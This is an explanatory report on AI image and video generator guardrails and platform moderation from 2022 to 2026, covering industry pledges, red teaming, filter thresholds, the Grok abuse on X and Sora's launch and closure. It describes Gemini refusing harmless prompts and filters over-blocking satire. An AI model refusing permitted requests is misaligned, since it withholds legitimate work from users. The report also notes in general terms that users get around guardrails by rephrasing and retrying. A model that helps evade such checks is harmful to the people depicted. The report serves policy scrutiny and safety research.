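# AI image and video guardrails and platform content moderation since 2022: what firms promised and what held

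## What guardrails and moderation commitments are

Guardrails are the measures that stop a generative AI product from producing or delivering content its maker forbids. Content moderation is the work online platforms do to decide which of their users' posts to keep up, remove, label or show to fewer people, and to carry out those decisions. The two subjects converged after 2022, as image and then video generators became cheap enough for anyone to use and good enough to pass for photography. Technology firms said that their generators would refuse abusive requests and that their platforms would take down abusive pictures.

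Much of the abuse involves deepfakes, which are realistic generated or altered images, videos or recordings of a real person or event. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, sorts them by the harm they do into those that demean a person, those that defraud and those that spread disinformation. Two kinds of sexual material recur throughout the subject. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, including generated ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of children. Most countries ban it, and many of those also ban machine-generated versions. The type of harm affects which remedy can work. A label may reduce the harm from a forged election video, but a fake nude can humiliate the woman in it even when every viewer knows it is fake.

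OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in a million of those were abusive and got past the guardrails, that would be 4,000 abusive images a week from one company.

### From prompt to picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To build one, a developer adds varying amounts of random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and trains a neural network to remove it. When a user types a prompt, a component called the text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The network starts from pure noise and, guided by those numbers, removes a little at each step until a picture is left. To save computing, the network usually works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Many video generators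 process a whole run of frames together in much the same way, so that a face stays consistent from one frame to the next.

When a user uploads a photo, the system can use it along with the text prompt, keeping the face and replacing the clothes or the background. This matters for abuse because the user can target anyone they have a photo of, without naming a famous person in the prompt.

A firm can intervene at five points: training, request, output, publication and account. Before training, it can remove pictures such as nudes or photos of celebrities from the data, which makes the model worse at producing them. A prompt filter checks the text or uploaded image before generation starts, and an output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Most safeguards run at one of these two stages, before or after the removal of noise, as Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) note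 in *GuardPaint*. Some researchers now add checks between these stages. *InGuard* (2026) describes tests of one detector that reads the encoded prompt and another that inspects the half-finished latent.

At publication, the maker can attach provenance data, information in or on the file that records how it came about, and a platform can label the post, show it to fewer people or remove it. The account is the last point, where a firm can warn, restrict or suspend the person responsible. Large developers combine several of these measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists filtered training data, a check on each request, a monitor over both uploaded and finished images, and two forms of provenance data. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, on its risks, tests and safeguards.)

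Checks on requests, outputs and accounts work only if the firm runs the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's filters. Ofcom found that some deepfake apps use open models that someone has deliberately trained further on harmful material. Deepfake apps include undressing apps, also called nudify apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

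### Makers, platforms and firms that are both

Some firms make a generator and leave publication to others. Midjourney, which made one of the first widely used image generators, is mainly this kind of firm. It can see the user's prompt and the resulting image, but it usually cannot track the image once the user has saved it. A platform such as the discussion site Reddit can see the post, the account and how many people viewed it, but not the prompt, and it often cannot tell which generator made the image or whether one was used at all. Ofcom accordingly makes developers responsible for filters and training data and platforms responsible for detecting deepfakes in circulation, while both have a role in labelling and in acting against users.

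Other firms do both jobs. Meta offers an image generator and runs Facebook and Instagram. Google makes generators and owns YouTube, which has added a photo-to-video tool to its short-video service. Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use within his social network X. OpenAI joined this group for a few months with Sora, an app for generating short videos and sharing them in a feed. The company had hoped Sora would grow into a social network, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). AP (2026) reported the decision to close it on 24 March 2026. OpenAI set 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for the interface that let other companies' software use the model, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

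A combined firm writes the rules for both what its generator may make and what users may post, and it holds the records of both. It can recognise its own pictures with far more confidence than anyone else's. Meta, for instance, was already marking images from its own assistant as "Imagined with AI" before it announced labels for AI images that users bring in from elsewhere. A combined firm also cannot blame another company when a picture from its own tool appears in its feed and breaks its rules. Its generation filter has failed, and if the picture stays up, its moderation has failed too.

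A firm that runs both an image generator and a social platform can still restrict the generator in one place and leave it open in another. In January 2026, after users had flooded X with sexualised edits of real people's photos, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit that investigates online abuse, reports that the tool remained available without a login on Grok's own website. By CIR's reading, British online safety law at that time covered the generator inside X but apparently not the one on the separate site, though both could produce identical pictures.

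### Commitments, policies and enforcement

A commitment is a firm's public statement of what it will do. It may be voluntary, part of a contract or a response to a legal requirement. It is useful as evidence only if someone could catch the firm breaking it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test, whereas an outsider with the right detector can check "All our images carry a watermark" on a few hundred images.

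Real commitments mix testable promises with vague ones. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to a list drawn up with the White House, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces. They made a nearly testable promise to put watermarks or provenance data on generated audio and visual content, with an identifier of the service or model that made it. They also committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but no staffing figure could show whether a firm had done so. The watermark promise applies only to systems that a firm introduces after it has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. The list also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which for images meant better than OpenAI's DALL-E 2, so a firm could release a weaker generator with no watermark and still keep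 its commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found that the text lacked "decidable criteria", so they split it into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. Based on public documents up to the end of 2024, the 16 companies that had signed by then averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate document from it. A company that did the work without publishing evidence would score badly, so the scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct.

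A legally binding commitment can still be vague. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, summarises the duty on providers as having "adequate technical safeguards", and someone will have to decide what is adequate. The White House watermark commitment was easier to check but carried no penalty.

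A policy is a firm's written rule, and enforcement is what the firm does to apply it. Enforcement depends on trust and safety, the staff and systems that create and apply a firm's rules against abuse, and it can weaken while the rule stays the same. X forbids child sexual abuse material. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* recounts that in 2025 NBC found hundreds of posts an hour on X advertising such material for sale, after X had parted with the vendor whose technology it had used to detect the material. X said it would use its own technology instead. Meta also has a gap between policy and enforcement. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) covers two decisions in which the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation, criticised the company as ineffective at protecting users from harmful deepfakes.

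### Three senses of "effective"

People who call a guardrail effective may mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Refusal is the easiest to measure. It means that the product turns down a request that states openly what the user wants. A tester submits a list of forbidden requests and counts the pictures that come back. Resistance is harder to measure. It means that the guardrail still holds when a determined user rephrases, retries and looks for gaps. Firms estimate it by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a product break its rules, but a red team that finds no gap may have run out of time or ideas. Harm reduction means that fewer people suffer the abuse, whatever happens inside any one product.

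A hypothetical photo editor refuses all 200 of an outside tester's plain requests to undress a colleague in a photo, which gives it a perfect score for refusal. It fails on resistance, because a man who wants such a picture of one particular colleague keeps trying after the first refusal and gets it on the thirtieth attempt. Ten other users give up after one refusal and make their pictures in an undressing app within a minute. Eleven people are now the subjects of fake nudes, as many as if the editor had had no guardrail. But if seven of the ten had lost interest instead of opening the app, the same guardrail would have spared seven people. A failure on resistance therefore does not show that a guardrail is useless.

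It therefore matters how many abusers are the kind who lose interest, but there is little evidence on this. CIR collected about 1,600 requests to Grok for abusive images from one hour on X and found similar or repeated wording in more than half of them. That suggests a good deal of casual copying, which a simple filter could stop. However, CIR gathered the requests by keyword search, which tends to return requests that resemble each other. CIR also observed that far less abuse was visible at scale on ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards. But abuse on Grok was easier to see, because Grok answered requests in public on X while people mostly use ChatGPT in private.

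Developers' own figures usually measure something between refusal and resistance. OpenAI tested one version of its Images 2.5 model with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In 77.0% of cases the result was a safe image, in 21.9% the safeguards blocked the request or the picture, and in 1.09% an unsafe picture would have reached the user. If everything the safeguards blocked really was forbidden, their recall, the share of forbidden items that a filter catches, was about 95%. The prompts were chosen to be hard, so the 1.09% does not apply to ordinary traffic. They were also a fixed set, so the test does not measure how well the safeguards resist a person who learns from each refusal and tries again.

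Such results also become outdated quickly because firms replace their models every few months. In spring 2026, Ahmed and Doyle of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran election disinformation tests on six image generators. They later repeated the tests, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) reports that only one company had shown real improvement by October.

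Evidence on harm is the scarcest. In 2024 Ofcom found that no major platform published figures specifically on deepfakes, so the regulator had to rely on surveys and outside research. In its own poll, 43% of people aged 16 and over believed they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, but that figure depends on their ability to recognise one.

All three kinds of success increase over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the rules allow. A generator that refused everything would pass any test of refusal or resistance, but nobody would use it. The requests wrongly blocked are usually political satire, because a filter can detect the politician in a prompt but not the satire.

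### Turning points, late 2022 to late 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Elon Musk completes his purchase of Twitter, later X, and starts mass layoffs about a week later. |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, including watermarks or provenance data; eight more follow in September. |
| 16 February 2024 | Twenty technology firms sign an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. |
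| 23 April 2024 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers adopt child-safety principles from the non-profit Thorn. |
| 7 January 2025 | Meta announces the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosens its content rules. |
| 19 May 2025 | The Take It Down Act becomes US law; platforms get a year to prepare for removing reported non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours. |
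| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the Sora app and becomes a platform as well as a maker. |
| 9 January 2026 | X restricts Grok's image tool to paying subscribers after mass abuse (CIR). |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will close Sora (AP). |
| September 2026 | The Oversight Board faults Meta's protection against deepfakes in two decisions (MediaPost). |
| 22 October 2026 | Ahmed and Doyle retest six image generators and find real safety improvement at one company. |
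| 2 December 2026 | The European Union's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material takes effect (European Commission). |

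## The voluntary pledges on AI images and video

Between July 2023 and September 2024, technology firms signed four public pledges relevant to generated images and video. The White House brokered two of them. One came out of the Munich Security Conference, and Thorn organised the other with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. Microsoft and OpenAI joined all four. Midjourney and xAI are not on any of the lists below.

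| Firm | White House, 2023 | Munich accord, 2024 (first 20 signatories) | Safety by Design, 2024 | White House, 2024 (promises about models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adobe | September 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No |
| TikTok, X | No | Yes | No | No |
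| Midjourney, xAI | No | No | No | No |

### Testing and watermarks: the White House list of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Firms "commit to internal and external red-teaming" and to publishing a report with each significant new model, including adversarial test results. They also "agree to develop robust mechanisms" for watermarks and provenance data, and promise tools for checking whether a file came from their own system. A firm would clearly breach these commitments if it released a new frontier image model without publishing test results, or without providing a way to recognise the model's output.

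The version that eight more firms signed in September 2023 covered any model stronger than the signing company's own best, not just models stronger than any then on the market. This made it harder for firms that trailed the leaders to ignore. The White House still named only five areas for red teams to concentrate on: weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. Sexual pictures of real people are not among them, and children appear only in a general promise about "protecting children". A firm could therefore keep to the letter of the pledge without testing whether its image generator would produce fake nudes.

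No one was responsible for checking whether the firms kept their pledge. According to the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), they accepted some third-party oversight without detailing who would audit them. They promised to report publicly on their models, but not on whether they were keeping the pledge.

Wang and colleagues checked the companies from outside. Two of the researchers, working separately, scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

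The companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance, averaging 92%. But half of them made no image or audio models and scored well without having to do anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment, and only Apple scored zero. Red teaming averaged 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests across all the risk areas the White House had named, and Adobe, which makes image generators, scored zero. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not, despite having the highest overall score.

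These scores can be too generous as well as too harsh. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material. The researchers awarded it while noting that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of such abuse.

Several firms published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disputed some of these accounts. Meta counted publishing documents about its models as sharing information on risks, but the researchers wanted evidence of more than public disclosure. *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories for their accounts a year after they signed, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found that the companies had taken real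 steps on red teaming and watermarking but had less to show on public reporting.

### Election deepfakes: the Munich accord

Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists TikTok, Snap and X among the first 20 signatories of the Munich accord. All three run large platforms and had stayed out of the White House commitments. According to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), the signatories argued that no single company, government or civil society group could deal with the technology's misuse alone.

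*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) uses weaker verbs than the White House list. Platforms are "seeking to detect" deceptive election content and "seeking to appropriately address" what they find. Developers are "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate". The prevention goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", which research alone would satisfy, and none of the eight steps requires a generator to refuse anything.

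The definition covers convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other "key stakeholders", as well as false information about when, where and how to vote, but a fabricated photo of strangers stuffing a ballot box arguably falls outside it. The firms also exempted models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

A firm that took even small steps would be unlikely to break such a pledge. The transparency step is the easiest to test, because an outsider can see whether a company has a public policy on deceptive election content. But the accord mentions publishing one only as an example of what a firm might do. It sets no deadline for progress reports and gives nobody the right to audit.

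The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed how the accord's 27 eventual signatories used three opportunities to report on their commitments. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to signatories in May 2024, and 85% of the companies gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September, and twelve responded to the Brennan Center's request in December. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times, while Meta and X missed at least one. Across the three rounds, the companies addressed an average of 66.4% of their eight commitments.

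The response rates don't show how much the answers varied in quality. Google reported €25 million in support for media literacy and fact-checking. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but described no mechanism. Stability AI, which makes open-weight image models, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation but named nothing it had contributed.

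These ratings establish little about conduct because they depend largely on whether a company filed a report and how well it described its work. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers accepted every claim as truthful and compared it with the actions that the accord suggests. For the same public education work, Google received a partial rating for a vague sentence in one report and a full rating for a detailed answer in another. Of the lowest ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had filed no report in that round.

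### Sexual imagery: one pledge on children and one mostly on adults

The Safety by Design principles are more specific about what developers should do. Thorn (2024) launched them on 23 April 2024 with nine signatories, and Amazon and the image-generation company Invoke joined later. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) reproduce the wording in *Safety by Design*. Signatories are "committed to detecting and removing" child sexual abuse material from training data, and to reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. They promise "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing" of whether a model can produce such material. They also undertake to address the risk that a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography could combine the two. The wording is weaker on provenance, where one suggested measure is "considering incorporating watermarking".

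A firm that released an image model without testing whether it could generate child sexual abuse material would clearly break its pledge. But Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating such material even to test a safety system, which restricts what its red teams can attempt.

The agreement called for progress reports, which have been published. Google described more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and an evaluation of over 700,000 model responses in 2024. It also disclosed that in 2025 it found abuse material in datasets it was preparing for training and reported the material to NCMEC. In its entry on training data, OpenAI states only that it takes steps to remove such material. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI have no entries of their own under the principle on developing models, only links to documents they had already published.

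Thorn did not audit the firms' accounts, but it offered to compare each one with the firm's promises and list what was missing. Under the principle on developing models, such lists, or statements that nothing was missing, appear for Civitai, a site that hosts other people's image models, and for Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Google, Meta or OpenAI. Outsiders therefore have less help finding gaps in the accounts of the firms whose generators reach the most people. Across all the firms, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, but almost no provenance measures in open-source releases.

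The pledges did not cover adults until 12 September 2024, when the White House (2024) announced commitments on image-based sexual abuse, its term for both non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to "responsibly sourcing their datasets", stress-testing their models against producing such images, and "removing nude images from AI training datasets". Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web many developers train on, made only the sourcing commitment.

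The promise to remove nudes applies "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", a qualifier that makes it nearly impossible to break. The promise also required little of some signatories. Anthropic, for example, told Thorn that it released no model with image output in the year to March 2025.

Google and Meta made none of these three promises. The White House credited Google with changes to its search engine and Meta with its ban on promoting apps that generate sexual abuse images. Both companies had promised Thorn that they would test their generators for imagery of children, but neither made a specific promise in any of the four pledges to test for fake nudes of adults. The announcement named no one to check the commitments and required no progress reports.

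### Where the pledges stood in late 2026

The 2023 commitments have no expiry date. The companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the White House did not specify whose regulations would count. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments. Both White House pledges are now on an archived government site. Statutes in the United States and Europe now regulate some of what the pledges covered.

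The Munich accord's eight steps applied only "through 2024". In June 2026 Verified Voting, an American election security group, published an open letter asking firms to commit to the accord for future elections and to issue periodic transparency reports (Verified Voting, 2026). By October senior Democrats in Congress were warning companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), published the same month, described significant flaws in the safeguards of popular chatbots.

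Safety by Design continues in a looser form. All signatories had agreed to report at regular intervals, but Thorn (2025) now describes an annual report for companies "who choose to participate". Thorn plans eventually to turn the principles into a technical standard that outside auditors could apply. In September 2025 a working group of the IEEE, the engineering body that develops the Wi-Fi standard, voted to send a draft of the new standard to ballot.

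On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. The 2023 list lacked such checks, but the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe concern corporate oversight of AI in general and do not renew the promises on watermarks or sexual imagery.

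### Whether reputation enforces a pledge

Defenders of voluntary pledges usually argue that a public promise gives critics something to hold a firm to. A firm that falls short risks bad press, lost customers and harsher laws. The Brennan Center wants regulation but accepts part of this argument, saying that scrutiny can "raise the reputational cost of noncompliance".

If reputation works this way, firms should do best on promises that outsiders can see. The White House scores are consistent with this, at 84% on watermarking among the companies that make audio or images and 35% on red teaming. But Wang and colleagues scored only published evidence, so work done in private was bound to score lower.

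Firms should also be more likely to answer when silence would embarrass them, and more of them did answer a senator than answered the Brennan Center, a non-profit. But a committee chairman can help write laws as well as attract publicity, so fear of regulation would produce the same pattern. The companies that ignored the Brennan Center faced no visible consequences.

Companies with famous brands have the most to lose, and on average they scored higher on the White House commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. Apple has one of the best-known brands in the world but came last, although it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

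The small firms that reported to Thorn every quarter come closest to a direct test, because Thorn published a list of what each still had to do. In July 2024 that list included checking generated images at Civitai and systematic red teaming at Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios. Both told Thorn in October that they had made no further progress, citing other priorities. By January 2025 Civitai had begun checking its output. Metaphysic again reported nothing new, and Thorn's annual report still listed its red teaming as missing. Public naming may have helped at Civitai, but it was clearly not enough at Metaphysic.

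Reputation should also make promises hard to withdraw, but recent evidence suggests otherwise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments as their models have grown more powerful. It covers a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, in which the best overall grade was a C+. The grades cover AI safety in general, so they bear on images only indirectly.

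The argument is weakest for firms that promise little. When users flooded X with sexualised pictures from Grok in January 2026, xAI broke none of the four pledges because it had signed none. X had signed only the one on elections. xAI still received bad publicity. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers and noted that xAI was under investigation over explicit images of women and children. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Two months later Musk signed the new accord at the White House on xAI's behalf.

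## Safety testing and release decisions before launch

Before releasing a finished image or video generator to everyone, a company usually runs its own tests, invites outside red teamers to attack the product, sets thresholds, gives a limited group of users access and publishes a system card. The voluntary pledges covered testing and publishing but left each company to decide whether its results were good enough.

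### From finished model to release

OpenAI took all five steps with its first video generator, Sora, which it previewed in February 2024 and released on 9 December. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the ten months in between.

For the internal tests, staff assembled prompts meant to produce nudity, deceptive election videos, and depictions of self-harm and violence. Some prompts came from early users and red teamers, and a language model wrote others to cover requests that users rarely make. Staff then checked how many of the forbidden requests and videos the filters caught. A company can repeat such tests on every new version, but they cover only attacks somebody has already thought of.

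In early 2024, outside red teamers tested a version of Sora without the safeguards planned for the product. From September, red teamers in nine countries worked on the product itself, making more than 15,000 videos with text prompts and its upload and editing tools. They found gaps in the filters on both uploads and finished videos. Their work continued into December, ending no more than about a week before the release and possibly after it.

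A filter scores each prompt or picture for how likely it is to break the rules and blocks those that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more abuse but also blocks more innocent requests. OpenAI adjusted its filter thresholds after the red teaming and made them stricter for uploaded images than for text. A company can also set a launch threshold, which is a result the whole product must achieve before release. OpenAI published test results for Sora but did not name any result that would have delayed its release.

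OpenAI released Sora in stages, starting with artists and filmmakers. Over nine months, more than 300 of them made over 500,000 requests. Artists found the visible watermark a nuisance, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. In November 2024 a group of the testers briefly opened Sora to the public in protest at what they called unpaid testing and publicity work, and OpenAI suspended early access within hours. At the December release, OpenAI admitted only adults and let only some of them upload pictures of people.

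Companies usually publish the system card on launch day, as OpenAI did with Sora's. By then they have already decided to release the product, so a critic who finds a gap in the testing can only ask for changes to a product already in use.

### Who can stop a launch

Bad results at any of the first four steps can delay a release, but usually only the company's own managers can order the delay. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a model until safety concerns were resolved.

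OpenAI also has a formal list of severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, which has become less relevant to deepfakes. In 2024 the framework tracked persuasion, the only listed category in which OpenAI thought Sora might be dangerous, because of impersonation and misinformation. By April 2026 the tracked categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The framework now covers images that give usable instructions for making a toxin, but not a convincing fake video of a politician.

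A bioweapons expert judged that a few test images from Images 2.0 were accurate enough to help a novice. In response, OpenAI treated the model as high-risk in biology and added a filter, then released it. The month before, OpenAI had moved oversight of safety from its chief executive, Sam Altman, to its chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to Axios, which cited *The Information*. That made Chen responsible for both producing new models and overseeing their safety.

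Google has published the clearest example of a launch threshold. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had set. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports the same for a later model and says the human red teamers worked in Google's trust and safety organisation, outside the team that built the model. Both models produce text. For video, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) reports that the model could change what people say in an existing video. Google released the model but restricted that ability at launch while it studied how to offer it safely.

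Meta has moved some of these decisions from human reviewers to software. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before a product team could launch it. Under the plan, the team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases immediately receive a decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering automating even reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Both accounts could be true if about 90% of changes are low-risk, but someone has to decide which ones are, and a team that wants to launch has a reason to describe its own change as low-risk.

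An employee with no role in approving a product has little power to stop it. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, produced violent and sexualised pictures with the company's image tool, Copilot Designer, and in early 2024 asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the tool used, and kept the tool on the market.

### Gemini's suspension and ChatGPT's looser rules

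In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after adding image generation. Users who asked for historical scenes had received images such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of Google Search, said Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts.

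A few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed the first fault before launch. When Google restored pictures of people in late August, after a six-month suspension, it offered them first to paying subscribers and still refused photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. Google had taken the whole feature down over a fault that mainly embarrassed the company and involved none of the kinds of abuse that the pledges were about.

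On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator inside ChatGPT and relaxed its rules on what images users could make. ChatGPT could now depict adult public figures unless they opted out, and it could show hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings. In the accompanying safety document, OpenAI (2025) warned that the new model had abilities the company's earlier image generators lacked, and that these created new risks.

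Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained in an essay that the company wanted to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create, and that a firm easily notices the harm from an image it allows but not the value lost when it refuses one. The opt-out for public figures also meant OpenAI did not have to decide who was famous enough to protect, but politicians and actors had to find out about the list and ask to be on it.

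The argument about lost value is a good one, because no one can measure what users lose when their requests are refused. It applies better to symbols in a history lesson than to pictures of a named person, which put someone other than the user at risk. OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this when it returned to video. Its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that the company made its policies stricter than those for image generation because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

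### Sora 2, from launch to closure

OpenAI released Sora 2 and the Sora app on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the use of people's likeness without consent and misleading videos as risks that needed attention. At launch, OpenAI limited access to invited users, did not accept video uploads and restricted uploads of photos showing people.

Sora's main protection was consent. Users could record their face and voice in a feature called cameo, later renamed characters, and choose who could put them in videos. They could see and delete any video that used their likeness, including other people's unpublished drafts. Sora was supposed to block all other real people, and it did not offer videos of public figures from text prompts.

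In practice, OpenAI let Sora depict what it called historical figures, including people who had died fairly recently. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things spread quickly. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting King while the company strengthened its guardrails. OpenAI maintained that showing historical figures served strong free speech interests, but conceded that families should ultimately control how their relatives' likenesses are used. Representatives of other dead public figures could ask for the same treatment.

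The protection for living people had also failed when Sora produced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never opted in. On 20 October, in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened the guardrail. AP later reported that OpenAI cracked down only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

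Some rules had become looser by the following spring. At launch every video carried a visible watermark, but OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) promises them only on "many outputs". It also says that users could now turn photos of family and friends into videos if they attested that the people shown had consented, whereas with a cameo the person depicted had given permission directly. OpenAI applied stricter filters to videos made from these photos than to those made with characters, and kept a watermark on any that users shared.

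The next day OpenAI announced on social media that it was closing Sora. It promised details on how users could save their videos but gave little explanation for the decision. A spokesperson said that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (Field, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, 2026). The company also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT (Axios, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026).

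Sora had about a million daily users at its peak but soon fell to less than half of that, while losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that making the videos cost $15 million a day. That figure is a cost rather than a loss, but Sora's revenue can hardly account for the gap. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* draws on the *Journal* to argue that OpenAI closed Sora mainly to free computing power for its coding and business products, not because of the bills or the legal risk over copyright.

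The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which had licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI and planned to invest $1 billion, though no money had changed hands. The abuse of people's likenesses was not among the reported reasons for the closure. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, told Field he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of harm.

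### What developers publish about their models

OpenAI and Google both still publish a document with each major image or video model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6, the November 2026 model that brought back a little motion as animated GIFs. Google released its video model Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card. The two companies' cards from the past two years differ a good deal in what outsiders can learn from them.

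| Developer and model | Red teaming by outsiders | Results of safety tests | Requests blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sora, December 2024 | Nine countries, more than 15,000 videos | For selected risks, with sample sizes | Partly |
| OpenAI, Sora 2, September 2025 | Yes, without numbers | By type of content | Yes |
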